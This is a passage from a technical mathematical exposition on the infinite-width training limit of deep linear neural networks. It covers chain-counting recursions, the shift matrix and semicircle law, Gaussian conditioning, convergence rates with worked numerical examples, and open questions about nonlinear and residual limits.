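Dropping the chains with repeated neurons would be of little use if the dropped part were complicated. To see what it contains, take J_k for an even k, whose chains end in the first hidden layer, and multiply it by m^(−1/2) Z. This adds one more crossing to every chain. If the crossing leads to a neuron that the chain has not visited, the result is a chain in J_(k+1). If it goes straight back along the last edge, the same entry of Z appears squared, and summing over the neuron just left gives the average of about m squared Gaussians, which is close to one. What remains is the chain without its last edge, a term of J_(k−1). The crossing can also lead to a neuron that the chain visited earlier, but there are too few such chains to matter. The result is

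$$m^{-1/2}Z\,J_k=J_{k+1}+J_{k-1}+R_k\qquad(k\text{ even}),$$

with Zᵀ in place of Z when k is odd. For the vectors K_k the roles of Z and Zᵀ are exchanged, and J_(−1) and K_(−1) count as zero. The mean square of each entry of the error R_k is at most C/m, where C depends on k but not on the width. For k = 1 and a single input it is exactly 2/m, so at width 10,000 the entries of the error have a typical size of 0.014, while the entries of J_2 and J_0 have size one.

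With k = 1, the recursion gives m^(−1) ZᵀZU ≈ J_2 + J_0. The two vectors are independent with variance one, so the mean square of an entry is 2, in agreement with the direct calculation. Applying the recursion again gives the longer products:

| Factors of Z and Zᵀ | Product applied to U | Mean square of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | J_1 | 1 |
| 2 | J_2 + J_0 | 2 |
| 3 | J_3 + 2J_1 | 5 |
| 4 | J_4 + 3J_2 + 2J_0 | 14 |

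The last column contains the Catalan numbers. For ten factors the mean square is 16,796, but it would still be one if each factor were a fresh random matrix.

To read off coordinates, one also needs the vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Divided by √m, the J_k and K_k form an almost orthonormal family:

$$\frac1m J_k^\top J_l\approx\delta_{kl}\,I_d,\qquad \frac1m J_k^\top K_l\approx 0,\qquad \frac1m K_k\cdot K_l\approx\delta_{kl},$$

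where δ_kl is one if k = l and zero otherwise. The mean square of each error is again at most C/m, so at width 10,000 two different vectors typically have a normalised inner product of about 0.01. The proof uses the moments again. To control |K_k|²/m, for example, it needs only that the second and fourth moments of the entries are within C/m of 1 and 3.

### The shift matrix

The recursion turns the random matrix into a fixed table of zeros and ones. Take two ordered lists of basis vectors, one for each hidden layer:

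$$\text{first layer: }J_0,K_1,J_2,K_3,\dots\qquad\qquad \text{second layer: }K_0,J_1,K_2,J_3,\dots$$

where each J_k stands for its d columns. Multiplying the vector in position j of the first list by m^(−1/2) Z gives, up to the small error, the sum of the vectors in positions j + 1 and j − d of the second list, where a position below one counts as nothing. The shift matrix Λ records this rule. Its entry in row i and column j is one if i = j + 1 or i = j − d, and zero otherwise. For two inputs its upper left corner is

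$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}
0&0&1&0&0&0&\cdots\\
1&0&0&1&0&0&\cdots\\
0&1&0&0&1&0&\cdots\\
0&0&1&0&0&1&\cdots\\
\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\vdots&\ddots
\end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, the third column corresponds to K_1 and has ones in the rows of K_0 and K_2, because m^(−1/2) ZK_1 ≈ K_2 + K_0. The transpose of Λ describes multiplication by m^(−1/2) Zᵀ in the same way.

Λ splits into d + 1 separate ladders, one for each column of U and one for V. Multiplying a vector by Z or Zᵀ moves it one rung up and one rung down on its own ladder. The ladders are unconnected before training, but updates to the middle matrix connect them by combining V with U.

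### Chebyshev polynomials and the semicircle

For d = 1 the ladder that starts from U is a classical object. Ignoring the errors, J_k is a polynomial in the alternating products of Z and Zᵀ, applied to U. Writing x for one factor, the recursion becomes

$$x\,p_k(x)=p_{k+1}(x)+p_{k-1}(x),\qquad p_0=1,\quad p_1=x,$$

so p_2 = x² − 1 and p_3 = x³ − 2x. These are the Chebyshev polynomials of the second kind, with the variable rescaled by a factor of two. They satisfy

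$$p_k(2\cos\theta)=\frac{\sin((k+1)\theta)}{\sin\theta},$$

and the recursion for them is the identity 2cos θ · sin((k+1)θ) = sin((k+2)θ) + sin(kθ).

They are orthonormal with respect to the semicircle law, the distribution on the interval from −2 to 2 with density √(4 − x²)/(2π). Substituting x = 2cos θ turns this density into (2/π) sin²θ dθ for θ between 0 and π, and the factors of sin θ cancel:

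$$\int_{-2}^{2}p_k(x)\,p_l(x)\,\frac{\sqrt{4-x^2}}{2\pi}\,dx=\frac2\pi\int_0^\pi\sin((k+1)\theta)\,\sin((l+1)\theta)\,d\theta=\delta_{kl}.$$

The semicircle comes from the distribution of the singular values of m^(−1/2) Z, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. For a large square matrix with independent entries, the singular values s_1, …, s_m fill the interval from 0 to 2 with the density of a semicircle folded in half. The vector U is random, so its squared component is on average the same along each direction, and the polynomial multiplies the component along direction i by p_k(s_i). When k and l are both even or both odd, J_k·J_l/m is therefore close to the average of p_k(s_i)p_l(s_i) over the singular values, which is the integral above. The J_k are thus nearly orthonormal because of how the singular values are distributed. The mean squares in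 the table are the even moments of the semicircle, starting with 1 for x² and 2 for x⁴.

### Gaussian conditioning

An older technique leads to the same vectors without counting anything. It relies on a special property of Gaussian matrices. Suppose that for a single vector U one has computed x = ZU. This fixes what Z does to U, but it gives no information about what Z does to vectors perpendicular to U. Given x, the matrix Z therefore has the same distribution as

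$$\frac{x\,U^\top}{|U|^2}+\tilde Z\Big(I-\frac{UU^\top}{|U|^2}\Big),$$

where Z̃ is a fresh Gaussian matrix, independent of U and x. Transposing this, multiplying it by x and dividing by m gives

$$\frac1m Z^\top x=\frac{|x|^2}{m\,|U|^2}\,U+\Big(I-\frac{UU^\top}{|U|^2}\Big)\frac{\tilde Z^\top x}{m}.$$

The coefficient of U tends to one. The entries of Z̃ᵀx/m are independent Gaussians with variance |x|²/m², which also tends to one. The result is U plus a fresh Gaussian vector, the same as J_0 + J_2. For longer products, one conditions on all earlier products with Z and Zᵀ. *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which each new vector is a linear combination of the earlier ones plus a new Gaussian vector and an error.

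Erwin Bolthausen developed this technique for spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, used it to analyse approximate message passing, an algorithm that reconstructs a sparse signal from a small number of linear measurements. The algorithm multiplies alternately by the measurement matrix and its transpose, applying a nonlinear function in between, which creates the same difficulty as training a wide network. Its update subtracts a correction term that cancels the counterpart of J_(k−1), the part that retraces its path. Bayati and Montanari proved that, for Gaussian matrices, a recursion for a single number tracks the algorithm's error as the problem size grows.

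Greg Yang's Tensor Programs make conditioning a general tool for neural networks. A tensor program is a finite sequence of operations, each of which either multiplies a vector by a random matrix or applies a function entry by entry to vectors already computed. A "master theorem" gives the joint distribution of all the vectors' entries in the limit. One early version allowed a program to reuse a matrix but not to use it together with its transpose. The next allowed transposes, but under restrictions that still ruled out AᵀAv, the case that matters here. *Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) removed the restrictions and used AᵀAv → v plus an independent Gaussian as its introductory example. The paper also derives the semicircle law from the theorem as a test of the method.

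### What each technique gives

Conditioning is the more general of the two techniques because it can handle nonlinear functions. Counting chains requires expanding everything into products of entries of Z, and Yang points out that there is no clean expansion once a function such as tanh acts on ZU. Linear networks don't have this problem. Counting chains also makes universality almost automatic, whereas the conditioning formula holds only for Gaussian matrices. Chizat and colleagues mention that later work has extended Yang's results to non-Gaussian matrices, so on universality the two techniques now differ more in the effort needed than in the results.

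In a general tensor program, a new vector can depend on all the earlier ones, so the limit that Yang and Hu derived for nonlinear networks depends on its whole history. In the linear case, the recursion involves only the vectors one step above and one step below.

Counting chains gives explicit rates, such as the C/m in the bounds above, but the proof does not show how the constants depend on k. Yang's theorems give limits without rates. Conditioning can also give rates, but the obvious approach, adding up the errors inherited from all the earlier vectors, gives bounds that grow exponentially with the number of iterations. *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models* explains this problem for message passing.

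Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, prove a general result for networks at initialisation. They use conditioning to show that the vectors in a tensor program are within order 1/√m of their Gaussian limits, measured by how far one distribution has to move to become the other. The theorem covers recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix many times, and, with an extra assumption, the attention layers of transformers. It requires Gaussian weights and functions with bounded slope. It applies to ZZU but not to ZᵀZU, because it has no operation for multiplying by a transpose. ZᵀZU is the first product beyond a single multiplication that appears when training a three-matrix network.

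## The infinitely wide deterministic network

In the Gaussian basis, multiplying by the random matrix Z becomes multiplying by the fixed matrix Λ. Writing all three layers in this basis turns training into a recursion for their coordinates. The recursion does not contain the width or any random numbers. Chizat and colleagues posted the derivation in 2022 and published it in *Communications on Pure and Applied Mathematics* in 2024.

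### From the weights to their coordinates

V already stands for m times the last-layer weights. The middle layer needs a similar rescaling, because its initial entries are about √m times larger than anything training adds to them. From here on, W stands for m times the change in the middle matrix since the start. The full middle matrix is then m^(−1/2) Z + m^(−1) W, and W starts at zero. In these variables the predictor and the μP updates are

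$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda&=\frac1m\,U^\top\Big(\frac{Z}{\sqrt m}+\frac{W}{m}\Big)^{\!\top}V,\\
U&\leftarrow U-\tau\Big(\frac{Z}{\sqrt m}+\frac{W}{m}\Big)^{\!\top}V\,\xi^\top,\\
W&\leftarrow W-\tau\,V\,(U\xi)^\top,\\
V&\leftarrow V-\tau\Big(\frac{Z}{\sqrt m}+\frac{W}{m}\Big)U\,\xi .
\end{aligned}$$

The layer-wise learning rates τm, τ and τ/m have all become τ.

In the two-matrix network, a single matrix H held the starting vectors. Here each hidden layer has its own basis. Let H₁ have the columns J_0, K_1, J_2, … and let H₂ have the columns K_0, J_1, K_2, …, in the order that defines Λ. The recursion for Z and the near-orthogonality of the basis vectors then take the form

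$$\frac{Z}{\sqrt m}H_1\approx H_2\Lambda,\qquad \frac{Z^\top}{\sqrt m}H_2\approx H_1\Lambda^\top,\qquad \frac{H_1^\top H_1}{m}\approx I,\qquad \frac{H_2^\top H_2}{m}\approx I .$$

Now write the layers as

$$U=H_1A,\qquad V=H_2B,\qquad W=H_2\,G\,H_1^\top .$$

A has d columns and one row for each basis vector of the first hidden layer. B has one entry for each basis vector of the second hidden layer, and G has one entry for each pair of basis vectors, one from each layer. Since J_0 = U(0) and K_0 = V(0), A starts as the identity with zeros below it, and B starts as a one followed by zeros. G starts at zero.

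Substituting these expressions into the forward pass gives

$$\Big(\frac{Z}{\sqrt m}+\frac{W}{m}\Big)U=\frac{Z}{\sqrt m}H_1A+H_2\,G\,\frac{H_1^\top H_1}{m}\,A\approx H_2(\Lambda+G)A .$$

The same calculation for the backward pass gives H₁(Λ + G)ᵀB. The update to W needs no approximation, because V(Uξ)ᵀ equals H₂B(Aξ)ᵀH₁ᵀ. Every update is thus a combination of the same basis vectors that describe the weights, and comparing coefficients gives

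$$\begin{aligned}
A&\leftarrow A-\tau\,(\Lambda+G)^\top B\,\xi^\top,\\
G&\leftarrow G-\tau\,B\,(A\xi)^\top,\\
B&\leftarrow B-\tau\,(\Lambda+G)A\,\xi,
\end{aligned}\qquad\qquad \lambda=A^\top(\Lambda+G)^\top B .$$

Each ≈ above introduces an error of typical size 1/√m, and every step carries forward the errors of the steps before it. Multiplying an earlier error by m^(−1/2) Z lengthens it by a factor of at most about 2, regardless of width, because the singular values of this matrix fill the interval from 0 to 2. The errors also enter ξ through the predictions, where the proof assumes that the loss has a bounded second derivative, as the square loss does. Over any fixed number of steps, the errors vanish as m grows, and the finite network's λ converges with probability one to the recursion's λ at a rate close to 1/√m.

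### Gradient descent on a fixed loss

The recursion has the same form as the original training rule, with Λ in place of the random matrix. To see that it is gradient descent, consider a linear network with first layer A, middle layer Λ + G and last layer B, all infinitely wide, and let

$$\mathcal E(A,G,B)=\int L\big(B^\top(\Lambda+G)A\,x,\;y\big)\,d\rho(x,y)$$

be its average loss. The chain rule gives

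$$\frac{\partial\mathcal E}{\partial A}=(\Lambda+G)^\top B\,\xi^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal E}{\partial G}=B\,(A\xi)^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal E}{\partial B}=(\Lambda+G)A\,\xi .$$

These are the terms in the recursion, so A, G and B follow gradient descent on 𝓔 with step size τ. Λ is not trained. Since Λ and G appear only as a sum, we can also describe this as training the middle matrix Λ + G, starting from Λ.

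The gradient structure is preserved because the basis is nearly orthogonal. The direction of steepest descent depends on the loss and on how one measures the length of a weight change. If U changes by H₁ΔA, the squared length of that change is close to m|ΔA|², and similar relations hold for V and W. Lengths in the coordinates therefore match lengths in the rescaled weights, so the directions of steepest descent match too.

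In these coordinates the change G is of the same order as the starting value Λ, even though training changes each middle weight by a vanishing fraction. The m² random entries of Z mostly act on directions that training never uses, and Z acts like Λ on the few that it does use.

If the data distribution changes from step to step, as in mini-batch training, ξ is computed from the current batch ρ_κ and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The limit is stochastic gradient descent on the infinitely wide network with the same batches in the same order. Each step follows the gradient of that batch's loss, but no single function decreases throughout training.

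With two weight matrices, and so one hidden layer, the limit network has only d + 1 hidden neurons, and Yang and Hu had already reduced this linear case to a finite recursion. With three weight matrices, the limit needs infinitely many neurons because Λ keeps moving coordinates to higher rungs of the ladders.

### Three steps by hand

This example uses a single input with x² averaging to one, the square loss ½(ŷ − y)², a best slope of 1 and τ = 0.1. Then ξ = λ − 1, and Λ has ones directly above and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training starts from A = B = (1, 0, 0, …) and G = 0, so λ = 0 and ξ = −1.

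For the first step, (Λ + G)A is the first column of Λ, which is (0, 1, 0, …). B gains 0.1 times this vector, and A gains the same by symmetry, so both become (1, 0.1, 0, …). G gains 0.1 in its top left corner. The new predictor is

$$\lambda=B_1A_2+B_2A_1+B_1G_{11}A_1=0.1+0.1+0.1=0.3 .$$

The three terms come from the changes in the first, last and middle layers, so each layer contributes exactly τ.

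At the second step, ξ = −0.7 and the updates have the factor 0.07. Now (Λ + G)A = (0.2, 1, 0.1, 0, …), where the first entry consists of 0.1 from Λ and 0.1 from G. This gives

$$A=B=(1.014,\;0.17,\;0.007,\;0,\dots),\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}0.17&0.007\\0.007&0.0007\end{pmatrix},$$

with zeros in the rest of G. The Λ part of the predictor is 2(A₁A₂ + A₂A₃) ≈ 0.347 and the G part is AᵀGA ≈ 0.177, so λ ≈ 0.524. A model with a frozen kernel follows λ ← λ + 3τ(1 − λ) and reaches 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.51.

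| Step | A and B | G₁₁ | λ | λ with a frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, …) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.1, 0, 0, …) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (1.014, 0.17, 0.007, 0, …) | 0.17 | 0.524 | 0.51 |
| 3 | (1.030, 0.219, 0.015, 0.0003, …) | 0.219 | 0.697 | 0.657 |

Writing the second step as a polynomial shows where the extra 0.014 comes from. If s is the factor multiplying the updates, which is 0.07 here, then

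$$\lambda(2)=0.3+3.1201\,s+1.21\,s^2+0.09\,s^3 .$$

The coefficient 3.1201 is 3 + 12s² + s⁴ from the μP calculation, evaluated at the first step's factor of s = 0.1. The coefficient's growth from 3 to 3.12 adds about 0.008. The other 0.006 comes from the s² and s³ terms, which appear because the layers move at the same time and their changes multiply. Yang and Hu observe the same effect in two-layer networks, where the change in the output is quadratic in the learning rate rather than linear as in the kernel limit.

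### Running an infinite network on a computer

The table also shows why an infinitely wide network can be trained exactly. Each step multiplies by Λ once, which moves coordinates by at most one index. After κ steps, A and B can therefore be non-zero only on the basis vectors J_0 to J_κ and K_0 to K_κ. G is one index behind because its update uses the values of A and B from before the step.

For ten inputs and 20 steps, A has at most 120 non-zero rows of ten numbers, B has at most 111 non-zero entries, and the non-zero block of G is 110 by 110. Together they hold at most 13,411 numbers, which give the exact state of the infinitely wide network apart from rounding. A randomly initialised network of width 1,000 has 1,011,000 weights and only approximates the infinitely wide network.

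The block of G grows with the square of the number of steps and would be 5,500 by 5,500 after 1,000 steps, but in practice much smaller arrays are enough. Chizat and colleagues noticed that truncating the limit network to a smaller width introduces an error that falls exponentially with the width kept, whereas the error of the randomly initialised network falls like 1/√m. In the hand calculation, the entries of A after three steps fall by factors of about 5, 15 and 45 from one rung to the next, so dropping the higher rungs introduces little error.

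### The distribution of the weights

The coordinates also determine the distribution of the individual weights. In the limit, row j of H₁ becomes a list of independent standard Gaussians Γ_j1, Γ_j2, … that belong to neuron j of the first hidden layer. Row i of H₂ becomes a separate list Γ̃_i1, Γ̃_i2, … for neuron i of the second hidden layer. The limits of the rescaled weights are

$$U_{j\ell}=\sum_a\Gamma_{ja}A_{a\ell},\qquad V_i=\sum_a\tilde\Gamma_{ia}B_a,\qquad W_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}\tilde\Gamma_{ia}\,G_{ab}\,\Gamma_{jb}.$$

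The first-layer weights of a neuron are therefore jointly Gaussian with covariance AᵀA, and each last-layer weight is Gaussian with variance |B|². In the example, |B|² is 1.01 after the first step and 1.11 after the third. Training changes only the coefficients, not the Gaussian lists, so the formulas describe the whole path of a weight. The covariance between V_i at two steps is the inner product of the two vectors B. In the example, the correlation between a last-layer weight's initial value and its value after three steps is 0.98.

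The changes in the middle weights are not Gaussian. After the first step of the example, W_ij = 0.1 · V_i(0)U_j(0), a product of two independent Gaussians, whose distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The changes in two middle weights that lead to the same neuron i share the factor V_i(0), so they are uncorrelated but not independent, and when one weight has changed a lot, the other probably has too. In the limit, the change in a middle weight is independent of its initial value, because each basis vector depends on any single entry of Z only to order 1/√m.

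Chizat and colleagues tested the limit with ten Gaussian inputs, a randomly drawn target and τ = 0.2. The path of the finite network's predictor approached the limit path as the width increased. The limit also predicts averages over neurons, such as the mean square of the last-layer weights, which tends to |B|².

### What a nonlinearity breaks

The derivation relies on every vector that training produces being a linear combination of the basis vectors. A single ReLU already violates this. With one input, take x = 1 and apply a ReLU to the first hidden layer. Its activations are

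$$\max(U,0)=\tfrac12\,U+\tfrac12\,|U| ,$$

where |U| is the vector of absolute values. The average of U_j|U_j| is zero, so |U| is nearly perpendicular to U, and both have mean square one. Half of the squared length of the activations thus lies outside the span of U. Multiplying |U| by m^(−1/2) Z produces a new Gaussian vector that is independent of J_1, so |U| starts a ladder of its own.

One extra ladder would not be a problem, but each training step adds more. An update changes U to U + sq, where q is another random vector, so the activations now contain |U + sq|, which is not a linear combination of U, |U|, q and |q|. Its product with Z is another Gaussian vector, whose correlation with the earlier vector m^(−1/2) Z|U| is the average over neurons of |U_j| · |U_j + sq_j|. This average depends on the step size, the data and all earlier steps, whereas Λ depends only on the number of inputs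 d and can be written down before training. With several inputs the problem is worse, because the activations for different examples are no longer combinations of d fixed columns.

Other linear architectures have the same closure, including residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) expresses the forward and backward states of a trained linear residual network as finite combinations of the initial Gaussian vectors, with coefficients that become deterministic as the width grows. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) treats deep linear networks as one of a few cases in which the limit keeps a Gaussian structure even though the network learns features.

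The nonlinear limit still exists, but it is much harder to compute. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that iterating the exact limit equations takes a lot of computation, and that the solvers that need less are approximate.

### Whether the nonlinear limit is a gradient descent

For networks with one hidden layer, the nonlinear limit is known to be a Wasserstein gradient flow. Training moves the distribution of weights across neurons in the direction that decreases the loss fastest, where the distance between two distributions is measured by the least movement of weights needed to turn one into the other.

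In 2022, Chizat and colleagues listed the question as open for fully connected nonlinear networks with more hidden layers, along with whether the limit has a continuous-time version and whether it converges to a minimum. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that the μP limit is well defined for deep networks but has no interpretation as an evolving distribution like the one for a single hidden layer. Several groups have proposed other formulations in terms of distributions. There has been more progress on convergence. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the features in each layer stay linearly independent during μP training and uses this to show global convergence, but it does not write the limit as gradient descent.

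The clearest positive result so far concerns residual networks. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, study networks with L layers, each of which has M neurons and makes a small correction to a hidden state h of D numbers:

$$h\leftarrow h+\frac{1}{LM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot h),$$

where φ is the activation function and u_j and v_j are the weights of neuron j. As L and D grow, with D much smaller than LM, a fixed number of gradient descent steps converges to gradient descent on a limit network. Depth becomes a continuous variable s between 0 and 1, and the sum becomes an average over Gaussian initial weights:

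$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\mathbb E\big[v(s)\,\phi(u(s)\cdot h)\big].$$

The trained parameters of the limit network are the weights u(s) and v(s) and the matrices that map the input to h and h to the output. During training, h stays in the subspace that these two matrices span at initialization. With ten inputs and one output, h needs only 11 coordinates, the same number as the hidden layer of the two-matrix linear network.

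This works because the activation function acts only on the scalars u_j · h, never on the individual entries of h. Each layer's contribution is small, so averaging over all LM neurons makes the state deterministic given the input and output matrices. In a fully connected network, the activation function acts on every entry of the hidden vector, and a random m by m matrix then multiplies the result.

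The result also weakens one reason for doubting that a gradient form exists in other cases. Most descriptions of nonlinear limits come from dynamical mean field theory (DMFT), a method from statistical physics that replaces a large random system with equations for its correlations and its responses to small changes. These equations refer to the whole training history, which seems incompatible with gradient descent, where the next step depends only on the current weights. The same three authors' *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (2026) had described the residual limit by a system of this kind, with conditional averages over Gaussian fields. Chaintron and colleagues recover the DMFT equations from their gradient descent with one integration by parts. For a Gaussian g with variance σ² and a smooth function Φ,

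$$\mathbb E[g\,\Phi(g)]=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\Phi'(g)] .$$

The left side is the correlation between a trained neuron and its initial weight, which the limit network can compute from its current state. The right side is the neuron's average sensitivity to that initial weight, and computing it requires tracing the weight's effect through every past update. The DMFT equations therefore depend on the training history because of how they are written, at least for these networks.

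The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU. Chaintron and colleagues do not know how far the approach extends when each layer's correction scales like 1/√L instead of 1/L. If D grows in proportion to LM, they do not expect the limit to have a similarly simple gradient-descent form.

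## How fast the predictor converges as width grows

Let λ^m(κ) be the predictor of a network of width m after κ steps, and λ^∞(κ) the predictor of the infinitely wide network. Chizat and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0,

$$\mathbb E\,\big|\lambda^m(\kappa)-\lambda^\infty(\kappa)\big|^2\;\le\;C_{\varepsilon,\kappa}\;m^{-1+\varepsilon}.$$

The average is over the random initial weights. The constant C may grow as the number of steps increases and as ε shrinks, but it does not depend on the width. If ε were zero, the typical error would fall like 1/√m, so one more correct digit would take 100 times the width. With ε = 0.1, it takes about 167 times the width.

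### Before the first step

At κ = 0 the error has an exact formula. In the rescaled variables, coordinate ℓ of the initial predictor is

$$\lambda^m_\ell(0)=\frac{1}{m^{3/2}}\sum_{i,j=1}^m V_i\,Z_{ij}\,U_{j\ell}.$$

The m² terms are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, so their sum has variance m² and each coordinate of λ has variance 1/m. The limit starts at zero, so the initial expected squared distance is exactly d/m. For d = 10, the root mean square error is 0.1 at m = 1,000 and 0.01 at m = 100,000. A bound that covers every step therefore cannot fall faster than 1/m, so only the ε and the constant could be improved.

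### After one step

One step is still simple enough to work out by hand. Take a single input with x² averaging to one, the square loss and best slope σ. For the initial weights, let u = |U|²/m, v = |V|²/m, p = |ZᵀV|²/m² and q = |ZU|²/m², which are all close to one in a wide network. Substituting the first update into the predictor gives

$$\lambda^m(1)=\lambda^m(0)+s\,(p+q+uv)+s^2\big[t+(u+v)\lambda^m(0)\big]+s^3\lambda^m(0)^2,$$

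where s = τ(σ − λ^m(0)) and t = VᵀZZᵀZU/m^(5/2). As m grows, λ^m(0) and t vanish and the formula reduces to 3τσ, the limit's first step. The mean square of the deviation from 3τσ is, to leading order,

$$\frac1m\Big[(1-3\tau+4\tau^2\sigma^2)^2+20\,\tau^2\sigma^2+\tau^4\sigma^4\Big].$$

The first term is the initial error carried forward. Linear regression with three times the step size would multiply that error by 1 − 3τ, and the 4τ²σ² comes from updating the layers simultaneously. The second term is new. The sum p + q + uv varies around 3 with variance 20/m (a standard deviation of 0.14 at m = 1,000), so networks of the same width learn at slightly different speeds.

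With τ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the root mean square error falls from 1/√m at the start to 0.86/√m after the first step. With σ = 3, it rises to 1.71/√m because a larger target increases the effect of the difference in speed. At m = 1,000, this is a rise from 0.032 to 0.054.

### Carrying the error from step to step

For later steps, Chizat and colleagues use induction. They split each layer into a basis part, which combines the vectors J_k and K_k using the limit network's coefficients, and a remainder. The remainder is zero at step zero because the weights are themselves basis vectors, and each step then adds to it in several ways. The table gives the length of each contribution to U or V, whose own length is about √m.

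| Source of error | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|
| The recursion for Z holds only up to R_k | Order 1 |
| Inner products of basis vectors are off by about 1/√m | Order 1 |
| m^(−1/2) Z multiplies the earlier remainder | A constant times the earlier remainder |
| The trained change W/m multiplies a remainder, or contains one | A constant times the earlier remainder |
| The error in the predictor changes ξ by about 1/√m | Order 1 |

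Every contribution is about √m times shorter than the layer itself, so the predictor's error should stay of order 1/√m.

Multiplying the remainder by Z needs the most care because the remainder depends on Z. The law of large numbers gives the length of the product only for an independent vector, so the proof needs a bound that holds for all vectors at once. A standard theorem on random matrices gives a constant C such that, for any t > 0, Z stretches every vector by a factor of at most C(√m + t) with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²). The probability that m^(−1/2) Z stretches some vector by more than a large fixed factor therefore falls exponentially in m, so such events hardly affect the averages.

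### Where the ε comes from

The proof also needs averages of higher powers, because it multiplies remainders by other random quantities that depend on them. The induction hypothesis is that at step κ, the remainder 𝔘 of the first layer satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,|\mathfrak U|^{\varrho}\le C_\varrho\,m^{\varrho/2-1+\alpha}\qquad\text{for every }\varrho\ge 2,$$

with similar bounds for the other layers. For ϱ = 2 the right side is m^α, and α = 0 would give the ideal rate. To bound the average of a product, the proof uses Hölder's inequality, which requires a slightly higher power of one factor than the one it is trying to control. This replaces α by α + δ for some small δ > 0. Over κ steps the exponent rises by κδ, so reaching a total loss of ε takes δ = ε/κ. For 20 steps and ε = 0.1, each step can lose a factor of m^0.005. The constants depend on δ, so a smaller ε comes with a larger C.

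The hypothesis only weakly limits the high moments of the remainder. For example, it would hold with α = 0 if the remainder were as long as the layer itself in a fraction 1/m of networks and zero in the rest. The bounds on the basis errors are just as weak, since they only put every even moment of an entry of R_k below C/m. The actual high moments are much smaller. With one input and k = 1, an entry of R_k is U_i times the average of m independent copies of Z² − 1, and its fourth moment is about 36/m². At m = 10,000 this is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, while the general bound is a constant times 10⁻⁴.

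For Gaussian initial weights, a standard inequality removes the loss. If f is a polynomial of degree at most D in independent standard Gaussians, then

$$\mathbb E f^4\le 9^D\,(\mathbb E f^2)^2,$$

and similar inequalities hold for higher powers. The entries of R_k and the errors in the inner products are polynomials of this kind, with degrees that do not depend on m. Their mean squares are at most C/m, so their fourth moments are at most C/m², their sixth at most C/m³, and so on. With these bounds as input, the same induction works with remainders whose lengths have bounded moments of every order, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality handles the products without losing any power of m. The result is

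$$\mathbb E\,\big|\lambda^m(\kappa)-\lambda^\infty(\kappa)\big|^{2n}\le C_{n,\kappa}\,m^{-n}\qquad\text{for every }n\ge1,$$

which for n = 1 is the original bound with ε = 0.

### From mean square to almost sure convergence

The theorem also states that λ^m(κ) converges to λ^∞(κ) almost surely, meaning that with probability one the error tends to zero along a sequence of networks of increasing width. The proof builds this sequence from one infinite random array, with the network of width m using the first m rows and columns.

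The mean-square bound alone gives a weaker result. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the error at width m exceeds a threshold η is at most C m^(−1+ε)/η². This tends to zero, so the predictor converges in probability, which is the relevant statement for a single wide network. Almost sure convergence requires ruling out such errors at infinitely many widths. The usual tool is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which requires the sum of these probabilities over all widths to be finite. The bound does not guarantee this, because the sum of m^(−1+ε) is infinite. If ε < ½, the sum over the square widths 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is finite, so the mean-square bound gives almost sure convergence along those widths.

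In the version published in 2024, Chizat and colleagues infer almost sure convergence from the mean-square bound without further argument. For Gaussian weights, the fourth-moment bound justifies this step, because it implies that the probability of an error above η is at most C/(m²η⁴), and the sum of 1/m² over m is finite.

### The measured rate

Chizat and colleagues also measured the rate in their experiment with ten Gaussian inputs, repeating each run 50 times. The error fell as 1/√m, which corresponds to the bound with ε = 0, at κ = 0 and at κ = 1,000. The rate was the same with uniformly distributed initial weights of the same variance.

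The error still visible after κ = 1,000 steps suggests that the examples left some directions undetermined. If they determined the best predictor uniquely, networks of every width would reach it once training had converged, and the error would be zero. The paper's use of a pseudo-inverse to compute the endpoint is consistent with this, since a pseudo-inverse picks one solution out of many. In an undetermined direction, a finite network starts with a random component of order 1/√m that no example corrects. The experiment is therefore evidence that the error does not keep growing over long training, but it does not show how large the error gets earlier in training.

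### Training for longer than the width allows

The theorem fixes the number of steps and then lets the width grow. It gives little information about a fixed network trained for a long time, because the proof provides no useful estimate of how C grows with κ. The induction bounds the size of each error without using its sign, so each step multiplies the previous bound by a factor above one, which naturally leads to exponential growth.

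Suppose, for illustration, that the bound on the squared error were 4^κ/m. It would stay below one for four steps at m = 1,000 and for nine steps at m = 1,000,000, so making the network a thousand times wider would add five steps.

The true error need not behave like this. In the one-input example, every network reaches the same single best slope if the step size is small enough for training to converge. The error starts at about 1/√m, may rise while the networks learn at different speeds, and then falls to zero. An argument that used the decrease in the loss could capture this. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues have such a result for networks with one hidden layer, where they bound the rescaled fluctuations throughout training.

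For three matrices, the missing step is an exchange of limits. Taking the width to infinity first lets one study the endpoint of the limit network's training on its own. Showing that a wide network ends near that endpoint also requires the error to stay small uniformly in κ, or at least for as many steps as training takes.

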